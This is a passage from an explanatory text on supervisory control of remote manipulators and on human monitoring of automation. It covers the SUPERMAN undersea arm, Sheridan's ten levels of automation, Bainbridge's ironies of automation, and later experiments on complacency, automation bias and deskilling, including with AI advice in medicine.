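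This limits what the operator can feel. A high b transmits contact forces strongly but makes the arm feel heavy when it moves freely, and a low b does the opposite. Ideally she would keep b low until just before contact and then raise it, but she has to know when contact is coming. Niemeyer and colleagues also warn that requiring every part to be passive often produces too much damping, and that a passive controller can't hide the slave's own weight and friction.

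A simpler method keeps the usual spring-and-damper connection and adds damping to each arm. For a constant delay, the added damping must be greater than the stiffness multiplied by half the round-trip delay. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a 2.6-second delay, it must be more than 500 × 1.3 = 650 newtons for each metre per second of speed. The operator would have to push with over 32 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water, to move her hand at 5 centimetres per second through empty space. With a 20-millisecond delay, the same movement would take about a quarter of a newton.

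Later methods track the energy in the system and add damping, or limit the controller's forces, only when necessary. Niemeyer and colleagues say this can improve performance significantly. But an operator on Earth would still feel a rock on the Moon 2.6 seconds late. ROTEX's designers left force feedback out of the control loop because the delay was too long. ROKVISS had a much shorter delay and gave its operators detailed force feedback from the space station.

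## The SUPERMAN undersea system and the levels of automation

Supervisory control was first proposed for use on the Moon, but by the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing it for the seabed. NASA had funded a large teleoperator programme in the 1960s as part of its nuclear rocket project, but it then cancelled the project, and Sheridan recalls little support for work on space teleoperation throughout the 1970s. The money for SUPERMAN came from sponsors with work to do under water. MIT's Sea Grant Program, which supports marine research, paid for the hardware and software, and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid for the experiments.

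In the decade after CURV recovered the hydrogen bomb, the number of remotely operated undersea vehicles in use grew from a handful to more than 50. One argument for them was cost. Brooks and Sheridan compared the hourly cost of welding on the seabed by divers, crewed submersibles and remote vehicles, and found that remote vehicles were cheapest below about 40 metres. But divers worked about four times as fast on average, so a remote vehicle saved money on a whole job only if it cost less than a quarter as much per hour. The other argument was safety, since commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate and one survey described 39 emergencies in 22 submersibles.

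A vehicle without a cable depends on sound signals, which travel slowly and carry only about 30,000 bits a second, compared with 3 million for an optical fibre. Brooks and Sheridan estimated that a coarse picture of 128 by 128 pixels would take two seconds to send, plus the signal's travel time.

### How SUPERMAN worked

SUPERMAN was Brooks's master's project. It connected an Argonne E-2, the same model of arm that Black had used in his delay experiments, to a minicomputer that the laboratory called Murphy, which had 64 kilobytes of memory. The arm had no touch sensors, so the computer estimated the force on the gripper from the effort at each joint.

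The computer was always in one of six states:

- **STANDBY**: the operator drives the arm by hand and chooses how to control it.
- **DEFINE**: she enters a program, mostly by pressing buttons.
- **EDIT**: she changes a program line by line.
- **EXECUTE**: the computer runs the program.
- **TAKEOVER**: control passes from the computer back to her hand.
- **STOP**: everything halts.

The operator entered commands with sixteen buttons on the console, most of which had a second function. DPATH recorded the arm's current position as a place to stop, and TPATH recorded it as a place to pass through. Other buttons entered commands to grip, open the jaws, move the arm a set distance, test a force, repeat a group of lines or display a message.

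To move to a DPATH point, the computer drove each joint along a smooth curve that began and ended at zero speed. For a joint going from angle q₀ to angle q₁ in time T, the curve is

q(t) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) × (3s² − 2s³), where s = t/T

Halfway through a movement, a joint had covered half its angle and was moving at 1.5 times its average speed. The computer worked out which joint needed the most time and gave every joint that much time, so they all arrived together. If the shoulder needed four seconds and the wrist two, both took four.

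### NUT-OFF, line by line

In full, the program for removing a nut had these lines:

| Line | Command | What the arm or computer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | RELATIVE | Treats all positions as measured from where the hand starts |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the start of the loop |
| 3 | DPATH | Goes to the nut |
| 4 | GRASP | Grips it with a set force |
| 5 | DPATH | Turns the hand 180 degrees |
| 6 | INCREMENT Y −300 | Pulls back 300 counts |
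| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | Tests whether the nut is resisting |
| 8 | GOTO 2 | If it is, jumps to line 10 |
| 9 | GOTO 3 | If it isn't, jumps to line 14 |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the "still attached" branch |
| 11 | INCREMENT Y 300 | Undoes the pull |
| 12 | OPEN | Lets go of the nut |
| 13 | GOTO 1 | Returns to line 2 |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | Ends the task, with the nut still in the gripper |

If the force tested in line 7 is above 100, the computer executes the next line. Otherwise, it skips that line. After line 13, line 3 returns the open hand to its original angle, so the wrist never has to turn more than half a revolution.

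Line 1 lets the same program work on a nut at any angle. Suppose the operator taught the program with the hand 50 centimetres along and 20 centimetres up, pointing right, and then pulled it back to 40 along and 20 up. From the hand's point of view, that is 10 centimetres straight back. If the next nut is 80 along and 60 up, and the hand has to point upwards to reach it, 10 centimetres straight back is now 80 along and 50 up. In three dimensions, the computer does this with matrices, which are tables of numbers that each hold a position and an orientation:

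new target = N × S⁻¹ × P

S is where the hand was when the lesson started, P is a later position in the lesson, and N is where the hand is when the operator starts the program. S⁻¹ × P gives the recorded position relative to the hand's starting position, and N × S⁻¹ × P gives the matching position in the new surroundings. If the arm can't reach one of the new positions, the computer cancels the run and reports the reason to the operator.

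Some of the other programs distinguished more outcomes. The one for putting on a bolt could detect three. If the bolt became hard to turn during its first revolution, its threads had crossed. If it came away easily when the arm then pulled, the threads had not engaged. Otherwise the arm kept turning until the bolt was tight.

The valve program was cruder. It turned the valve in half-turns until the wrist met a certain resistance, then displayed "VALVE OPEN". A valve that had seized shut would resist in the same way and produce the same message. The operator would have to know that the message was triggered by resistance, and check the valve with the camera.

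### Taking over from the computer

Brooks and Sheridan also ran a small test of how people handle a sudden takeover. Two people watched the arm draw a wandering line with a pen. If the pen entered a marked circle, they had to take control, steer around an imaginary wall and finish at a target. They did this with a joystick that set the arm's speed and with the master arm, whose position didn't match the slave's at the moment of takeover.

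Both people finished about two seconds sooner on average with the master arm, even though the computer was removing the mismatch while they worked. They strayed furthest from the best path after abrupt changes, such as the takeover and the corner of the wall. The largest errors were about 18 centimetres for one person and 9 for the other. Brooks and Sheridan considered these too large to be electrical or mechanical effects and attributed them partly to reaction time. Both people were watching for the emergency and had no other task.

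### The six tasks

For the main experiments, Brooks and Sheridan chose tasks that an undersea arm might have to do. The operator fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, removed a nut, sorted thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, opened or closed a valve, and filled a bucket with plastic beads that stood in for marine soil. She saw the arm only on television, through either one camera or two.

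The experimenters tested four kinds of manual control. The simplest was a set of switches, one for each direction of movement, which drove the arm at a preset speed. With a joystick, the operator could vary the speed by pushing further. The other two methods used a master arm, one with force feedback and one without. The experimenters compared each method with supervisory control, in which the operator used the same manual method for part of the job and a program did the rest.

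The system could impose a delay of up to six seconds, but Brooks and Sheridan didn't have time to test supervisory control with one. In their tests, the pictures were clear and continuous, and the arm responded at once. They described this as the best case for manual control, since a delay could only make it worse. The results therefore concern whether supervisory control is useful without a delay, although it was first developed to deal with delays.

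| Task | Operator's part under supervision | Manual methods that were faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a tool | Pressed a button | Master arm with force feedback |
| Return a tool | Pressed a button | Master arm with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Lined the gripper up with the nut | Master arm with force feedback |
| Sort blocks | Gripped each block and chose its bucket | Master arm, with or without force feedback |
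| Turn a valve | Lined the gripper up with the valve | None with one camera; at least the master arm with force feedback with two |
| Dig | Positioned the shovel | Master arm, with or without force feedback |

Brooks and Sheridan's main conclusion was that supervisory control improved on every manual method except the master arm with force feedback. This fairly summarizes the tool and nut tasks, but in sorting and digging, a master arm without force feedback was also faster than supervision. They concluded that picking up blocks doesn't require a sense of force. This task also gives a program less to do, because the operator has to find and grip each of the thirteen blocks, and the computer only carries them to a bucket.

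They also divided the time for each manual method by the time with the force-feedback master. This ratio was lowest for the master arm without force feedback, higher for the joystick, and highest for the switches. For a given task, the ratios were roughly the same for trained and untrained operators, but they differed between tasks. When they divided manual times by supervisory times, they found that untrained operators gained much more from supervisory control than trained ones. The gains were greatest for fetching and returning tools, where the computer did everything after the operator pressed the button.

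Supervision also reduced errors. Most were collisions, and the others were dropped objects and badly seated tools. In their later paper on the same experiments, Brooks and Sheridan wrote that supervisory control lowered error rates in all cases, but in the original report, digging with a master arm was an exception. People also made a new kind of mistake when sorting blocks. They sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket.

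A second camera helped with precise work such as removing the nut, but made little difference to sorting or digging. When fetching a tool, people made more errors with two views than with one, perhaps because they had to keep switching between views. They often made fewer errors with the switches than with the joystick, because the switches were so laborious that people took more care, and because turning a nut or valve needed only one switch.

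In theory, a computer could copy an expert's best movements and be at least as fast. But Brooks and Sheridan say SUPERMAN lost time calculating positions and paths and checking its sensors. People also blended and adapted their movements, while the programs moved in fixed steps.

### How far to trust the results

Only seven people took part. Four had about 20 hours of training each, and two had three hours. The seventh was Brooks, who had over 200 hours of practice and knew the system intimately. Three people did each of the first four tasks, and only Brooks did the last two. For fetching a tool, returning it and removing the nut, the main averages combine the results of Brooks and one other person, and leave out those of the untrained person.

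His experience may have mattered less than it seems, since one of the trained subjects was faster than he was after five minutes' practice and made fewer errors. But this also shows how much an average of two people can depend on which two are tested. Brooks and Sheridan ran no significance tests.

They also calculated some of the supervisory times. A full set of trials would have taken 1,120 runs, and they cut this to 680. For the nut and the valve, people did the whole job by hand, and the experimenters noted how long they took to reach the nut or valve and line up the gripper. They then used

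supervisory time = time to line up by hand + time for the program to run

Suppose an operator takes 12 seconds to line up the gripper with a joystick and the program takes 40. The calculated time is 52 seconds, although nobody has done the task that way. The real time would be longer if the operator paused to check the alignment and press the button, or if the program needed a more exact alignment than a person who can correct it while turning. For digging, the supervisory times came from a single run of nine scoops with each manual method.

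The measured times did not include writing the programs, which was done beforehand. Sheridan and his student William Verplank had predicted that supervision would be slower than manual control for simple tasks, because the operator has to instruct the computer first, and faster beyond some level of complexity. The experiments couldn't settle this. When Brooks and Sheridan tried to rank the six tasks by complexity, using the manual times, the order changed with the method of control. For a job that an operator will do only once, writing the program could easily take more time than it saves.

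People complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual trials, so the experimenters gave them rests. They ran the supervisory trials one after another and noticed no such complaints. From this unplanned comparison, they suggested that supervision might have a greater advantage in long jobs, but they hadn't tested this.

### Ten levels of automation

Supervision in these tasks ranged from pressing one button to gripping thirteen blocks by hand. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had proposed a scale for describing such differences. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

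1. The person decides what to do, and the computer at most carries it out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer also recommends one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
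7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should get a report.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

A person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and, at least for that action, out of the loop from level 7 up. The steps between levels differ in size and kind. Moving from level 6 to level 7 removes her chance to stop the action, while moving from 7 to 8 changes only what she is told about it afterwards.

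The scale is mostly about decisions, but a computer can also help by collecting information or doing the physical work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They recommended choosing the degree at each stage mainly by its effect on the operator, including workload and situation awareness, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

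NUT-OFF might be classified like this:

| Stage | Person | Computer | Degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Finds the nut on television | Measures the force on the arm | Medium |
| Analysing it | Notices if the gripper slips | Compares the force with 100 | Medium |
| Deciding | Chooses the nut and when to start | Chooses whether to turn it again | Low for starting, high for turning |
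| Acting | Brings the gripper to the nut | Grips, turns and pulls | High once the program starts |

Even in the four-stage version, a stage doesn't have a single level, because the level depends on how finely one divides the task. The choice of nut is at level 1 of the original scale. The decision to turn it again is close to level 6, though the computer doesn't announce each turn in advance, and it drops to level 5 if the operator runs the program one line at a time.

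### The dispute over levels

Some researchers think this kind of classification directs designers to the wrong problem. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that people and machines doing a job together depend on each other, and that designers should begin with those dependencies. For each part of the job, they ask who can do it and who could help. Each partner must then be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it.

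In NUT-OFF, a second camera helps the operator notice that the gripper has slipped off the nut, without changing the level of automation. A "nut lost" button would let her report the slip, and might not change the level either. Two systems at the same level could therefore work very differently when something goes wrong.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found that studies of levels of autonomy hadn't been much help in designing systems, and recommended that the department stop using the levels. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, allow the division to change during a mission and between ranks of command, and make the trade-offs visible.

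Defenders of levels reply that designers have to choose one whether or not they give it a number. Endsley's *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) argues that the choice affects how well operators understand what is happening and how well they perform, an effect researchers have measured in experiments. The 2000 model also answers part of the criticism, because it allows different degrees of automation within one system. The paper presenting it acknowledges that automation can create new work in coordinating with the machine.

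The objection is strongest against using a single number as a specification. A designer who knows that a system is at level 6 knows that it will act unless someone stops it, but still has to find out whether the operator will notice a problem, understand it and stop the system in time. But a detailed account of how the operator and the machine depend on each other would also have to include the level, because it has to cover what the machine does when the operator does nothing.

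### What Sheridan still wanted to know in 1987

Nearly a decade after the ten levels of automation appeared, Sheridan drew up a list of research needs for NASA's planned space station. One was how to decide what to control by hand and what to leave to the computer. He wrote that this question had no general solution and that designers would probably have to settle it separately for each kind of task. He thought a simulator for trying out commands might help.

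Several of the problems concerned what the operator could perceive. Operators still had trouble judging depth on television. They also easily lost track of where the remote arm was, which way it was pointing and how fast it was moving, because they had no peripheral vision and couldn't feel its position as they could their own arm's. Sheridan proposed more cameras, wider views and computer-drawn pictures.

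Others concerned movement. Most remote hands were still simple pairs of jaws, and he said it wasn't clear what a second independent motion in the hand would be for. An arm with six joints mounted on a vehicle can put its gripper in the same place in infinitely many ways, because the vehicle can move too. People choose among such possibilities whenever they lean forward to pick something up, but engineers had no general method for doing so.

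Supervisors had trouble both instructing robots and using the information computers gave them. A robot usually starts with no data identifying the objects around it, so the operator might have to touch each one with the arm or point at it with a laser before the robot could follow an instruction such as "clean that". Computers could combine several uncertain measurements into an estimate of the arm's position, with a probability for each possibility. But people shown such estimates in studies tended to reduce them to an average and ignore the other possibilities. Sheridan wanted displays that would show the uncertainty in a form people could use.

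Sheridan considered help with failures particularly important. An operator may not notice that a part has failed if she isn't using it. If she does see an abnormal reading, the cause may be in another part that feeds the one she is looking at. A computer could compare each reading with what a working machine should produce and suggest where the fault lies, but Sheridan expected the operator to make the final judgement.

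Finally, the field had no accepted way to compare the performance of remote manipulators. Engineers didn't use words like "accuracy" and "repeatability" consistently. Sheridan wanted common measures of speed, strength, accuracy and reliability, and much larger controlled comparisons of astronauts working with their own hands, by direct teleoperation and by supervisory control. He proposed starting these comparisons in laboratories and water tanks, then repeating them on the Space Shuttle and the space station.

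## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Sheridan's plans for the space station relied on an operator who could judge what had gone wrong and take over. Four years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had argued that automation makes people worse at doing this. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants that run a continuous or batch process, though some of its examples come from aircraft. Bainbridge reported no experiments of her own, but much of the later laboratory work can be read as a test of her argument.

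### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge describes two problems with designers trying to remove human operators from a system because they consider them unreliable. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. They also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting. Usually the operator has to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

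Taking over requires skill at the controls. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may be a beginner again. She then has to wait for the result of each action before trying the next, and if the result looks wrong, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the action. Because the plant is probably already behaving strangely when she takes over, Bainbridge concludes that she should be more skilled and less busy than average.

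The operator also needs to understand the plant well enough to work out a response to a new situation. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a subject someone passed an exam in at school and has ignored since. She doubts that classroom teaching can replace experience, because people develop this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing the results. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Some observers worried that the plants depended on skills that the next generation would never acquire.

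Even an expert needs time to learn the current state of a process. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. More than memorising readings, they were working out what the process would do next and what they would have to do about it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer gets no such preparation.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks.

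She thought checking a computer's decisions was harder still. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person can and consider more variables, so nobody can verify each step as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decision seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why the operator's opinion should prevail.

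The job is also unpleasant. Bainbridge calls it "very boring but very responsible" and says it gives people no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Her argument implies that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because a system that hardly ever fails gives its operators no practice at stepping in.

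### Names for the problem

Later researchers used more precise terms, such as *situation awareness*. Suppose a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a constant level. An operator with good situation awareness might notice that the inlet valve is unusually far open, realise that the tank must be leaking, and foresee that the level will drop once the valve can open no further. An operator who looks only at the level would see nothing wrong. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a fault in this way, by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limit, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

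The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people intervene more slowly and less effectively when they have been watching automation instead of doing the task. *Automation complacency* is checking a usually reliable machine too little. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator who ignores the leaking tank because no alarm has sounded makes an *error of omission*. She makes an *error of commission* if she drains the tank because the computer wrongly reports an overflow, even though the gauge shows a normal level.

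An operator with several jobs has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect the machine that rarely fails. "Complacency", the word US accident investigators used about the test driver in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, sounds like a criticism of the operator, but a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator should have been checking more often. That depends on how often the machine fails, how much damage a failure does, and what the operator would have left undone while checking.

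### Missing a failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave what they described as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

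Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. For some, the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a routine whose reliability was always low, so the result suggests that people monitor a predictable machine less closely even if it isn't especially reliable.

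When the participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the other tasks had drawn their attention away. It also qualifies Bainbridge's claim that people can't monitor for long, although a half-hour session that contains malfunctions is very different from months of night shifts in which nothing happens.

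Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays the central role in both complacency and automation bias. They found that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Automation bias can also influence teams as well as individuals. An employer therefore can't count on solving the problem by telling people to be careful or by adding a second person to monitor the automation.

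### Recovering from a failure

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment in which people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness was lower. The more control they had kept while the system was working, the less awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

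The problem appeared within a single experiment, probably too quickly for anyone's skills to have decayed, so people can evidently fall out of the loop even when they can still do the task. Studies this short can't test Bainbridge's other claim, that operators lose their skills over months and years.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tried to find out which part of a task is safest to automate. They divided the work into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both in various combinations. Thirty people performed a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times.

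| What Endsley and Kaber automated | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Carrying out the chosen action | The largest improvement in normal running, but worse recovery after a failure |
| Generating options jointly with the person | Significantly worse performance than when either generated them alone |
| Selecting an option | Lower workload and better situation awareness, with only slightly better performance |

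The result for carrying out actions applies directly to programs like NUT-OFF, which took over the turning and pulling from the operator. The other two results are harder to fit into a simple rule. Sharing a function kept the person involved but made performance worse. People knew more about the situation when the computer chose the action, perhaps because they had more time to look around.

### The trade-off between routine work and failures

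With samples this small, a single experiment could easily mislead. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and ranked systems by *degree of automation*, using the four-stage model of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The degree rises when a computer does more of the work within a stage or takes on a later stage.

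A higher degree of automation clearly improved performance in routine operation and, less consistently, tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, performance was worse and situation awareness was lower. Researchers sometimes call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when designers had the computer choose actions instead of only analysing information.

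Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose it saves 10 seconds on every job it completes, and each failure takes the operator 300 seconds longer to sort out than if she had been working by hand. Thirty successful jobs save 300 seconds, so the automation breaks even if it fails once in every 31 jobs. If it fails once in a thousand jobs, it saves almost 10,000 seconds for every 300 it loses.

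This calculation counts only time, so the average can be misleading for a power station, where a failure may do much more harm than lost time. It also treats the 300 seconds as constant. If Bainbridge is right, that figure will rise as failures become rarer, because operators will get less practice at fixing them.

Several researchers have questioned whether the trade-off is solid enough to guide design. David Kaber, Endsley's partner in the 1999 experiment, was concerned that individual experiments on levels of automation showed inconsistent trends. In their response to him, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and doubted that anyone could use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They thought complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from so many interactions that it is essentially unpredictable. They preferred to study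 complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they found.

Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for the trade-off among operators in a power-plant simulator and didn't find it, a result they published in 2020 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study hadn't properly tested the trade-off because it had found no effects of the degree of automation. They argued that automation has to make a difference in normal operation before a study can test how much it harms performance when it fails.

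The reply weakens the simulator result as evidence that the trade-off doesn't exist, but it doesn't help a designer much. If increasing the degree of automation in a realistic control room has no measurable effect, then it isn't a useful thing to adjust. A control room has a trained crew, alarms and written procedures, and any of these might matter more than how the engineers divided the decisions between crew and automation. Wickens (2017) had earlier defended the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens has a stake in the debate, since he helped to write both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis.

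Research on cars disagrees in similar ways. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found an unsuitable mental workload in drivers using partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

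The evidence for the trade-off is therefore strongest for one person working on a simplified task. The trade-off is a reasonable warning in other settings, but it cannot be used to calculate how a particular crew will perform.

### Practice by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that was out of the question, she said, the company had to provide a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but people need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has anticipated, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

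*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how automation had affected pilots' skills. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, or recognising an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

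This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected people to lose the fine timing of their movements, but it supports what she said about knowledge. A few minutes of hand-flying might therefore preserve the wrong skill, unless the pilot also has to navigate and diagnose faults without help.

### Adaptive automation

A system with *adaptive automation* changes how work is divided between the operator and the computer while it is running. For example, the computer might take over a task when the operator is overloaded and give it back when she has time. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

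Bainbridge reviewed early studies that suggest when a computer should help. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the environment was abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot gave them time to think. Under Chu and Rouse's rule, the computer began making decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was flying by hand, and when three were waiting if the autopilot was on.

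Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether people monitor automation better after temporarily doing the automated task themselves. As in the 1993 experiment, participants did tracking and fuel management while a computer monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected few of the computer's failures. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the computer took over again. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants for whom the computer had monitored the engines throughout.

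This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but the experiment had three 30-minute sessions, so it can't show how often an operator would need such a spell over a working life. Switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time, and the operator has to know at every moment which tasks are hers. Otherwise, as Bainbridge points out, the same problems will arise as in a human team that hasn't agreed who is responsible for what.

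An adaptive system can also take over when its operator doesn't want it to. Bainbridge cites an observation that people were content to leave most of the work to a computer when they weren't busy, but overrode it much more often when they were. A system that takes over when the workload is heavy may therefore do so when the operator trusts it least. Adaptive automation is still a common proposal, and Johnson (2025) discusses it as a response to the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found.

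### Showing how confident the machine is

An operator who knows that a computer is right 80 per cent of the time doesn't know whether a particular recommendation is right. If the computer displays a confidence level for each recommendation, she can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which thirty flight instructors each flew 28 simulated approaches with a computer that advised them on how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the computer was overall, and the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more willing to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the computer's accuracy better.

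The display can help only if the computer's reported confidence is justified. A computer that reports high confidence when it is wrong would direct the operator's attention away from its worst mistakes. The same problem arises with the leaking tank, because a controller that doesn't represent leaks has no basis for lowering its confidence estimate.

More generally, Bainbridge worried that a display that makes everything obvious might teach people little about the process, because they remember information better when they have to think about what it means. Such a display would help them react quickly to familiar events but leave them less prepared for unfamiliar ones. She admitted that this was speculation.

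### Checking that the operator is awake

Some employers try to enforce attention. The classic method is to make the operator log readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge dismissed it because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a button that the operator has to press every few minutes could show that she is awake, but not that she knows what the process is doing.

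Another idea is to make failures more common, for example by inserting false ones, so that there is more to notice. Bainbridge thought this would be a mistake if it made the computer seem to fail, because the operator would stop trusting it. Distrust can also be inefficient. She mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's decisions. The 1993 experiment seems to support making failures more common, since people monitored an inconsistent machine more carefully, but it would not be sensible to make a safety system less reliable for half of every shift to keep its operator alert.

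Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's criticism to the main remedies of human factors engineering, arguing that training, procedures, design and automation can each make a problem worse. Their argument is plausible for some of the examples above, such as logs that take up attention and procedures that discourage thought. But it seems too gloomy about the engine-monitoring and icing experiments, in which the remedies worked, at least in the laboratory.

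Sometimes the best remedy is to stop relying on the operator. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. She thought failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. In her view, engineers shouldn't build a plant if they couldn't provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

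### When the machine gives advice

Doctors, managers and many other people now receive recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI), and their employers often expect them to catch its mistakes. These people usually have more time to decide than a pilot or a plant operator does. But they may find the AI harder to understand, and its performance can drift as conditions change, so a doctor who has learned when to trust it may later trust it at the wrong times.

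Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three things an employer might want from the person overseeing an AI system. The least demanding is *handover*, in which she takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, she also has to identify bad outputs from a system that appears to be working. The most demanding is *synergy*, in which she corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that the two together can do better than either would separately.

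A randomised trial suggests that even people with training find errors hard to detect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. Because the others received correct advice on those three cases, some of the gap may reflect how much that advice helped them. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the gap came from doctors being misled by the errors.

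A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, bears more directly on Bainbridge's worry about skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths, and counted only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients, but it was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors lost some of their ability to find growths unaided within months.

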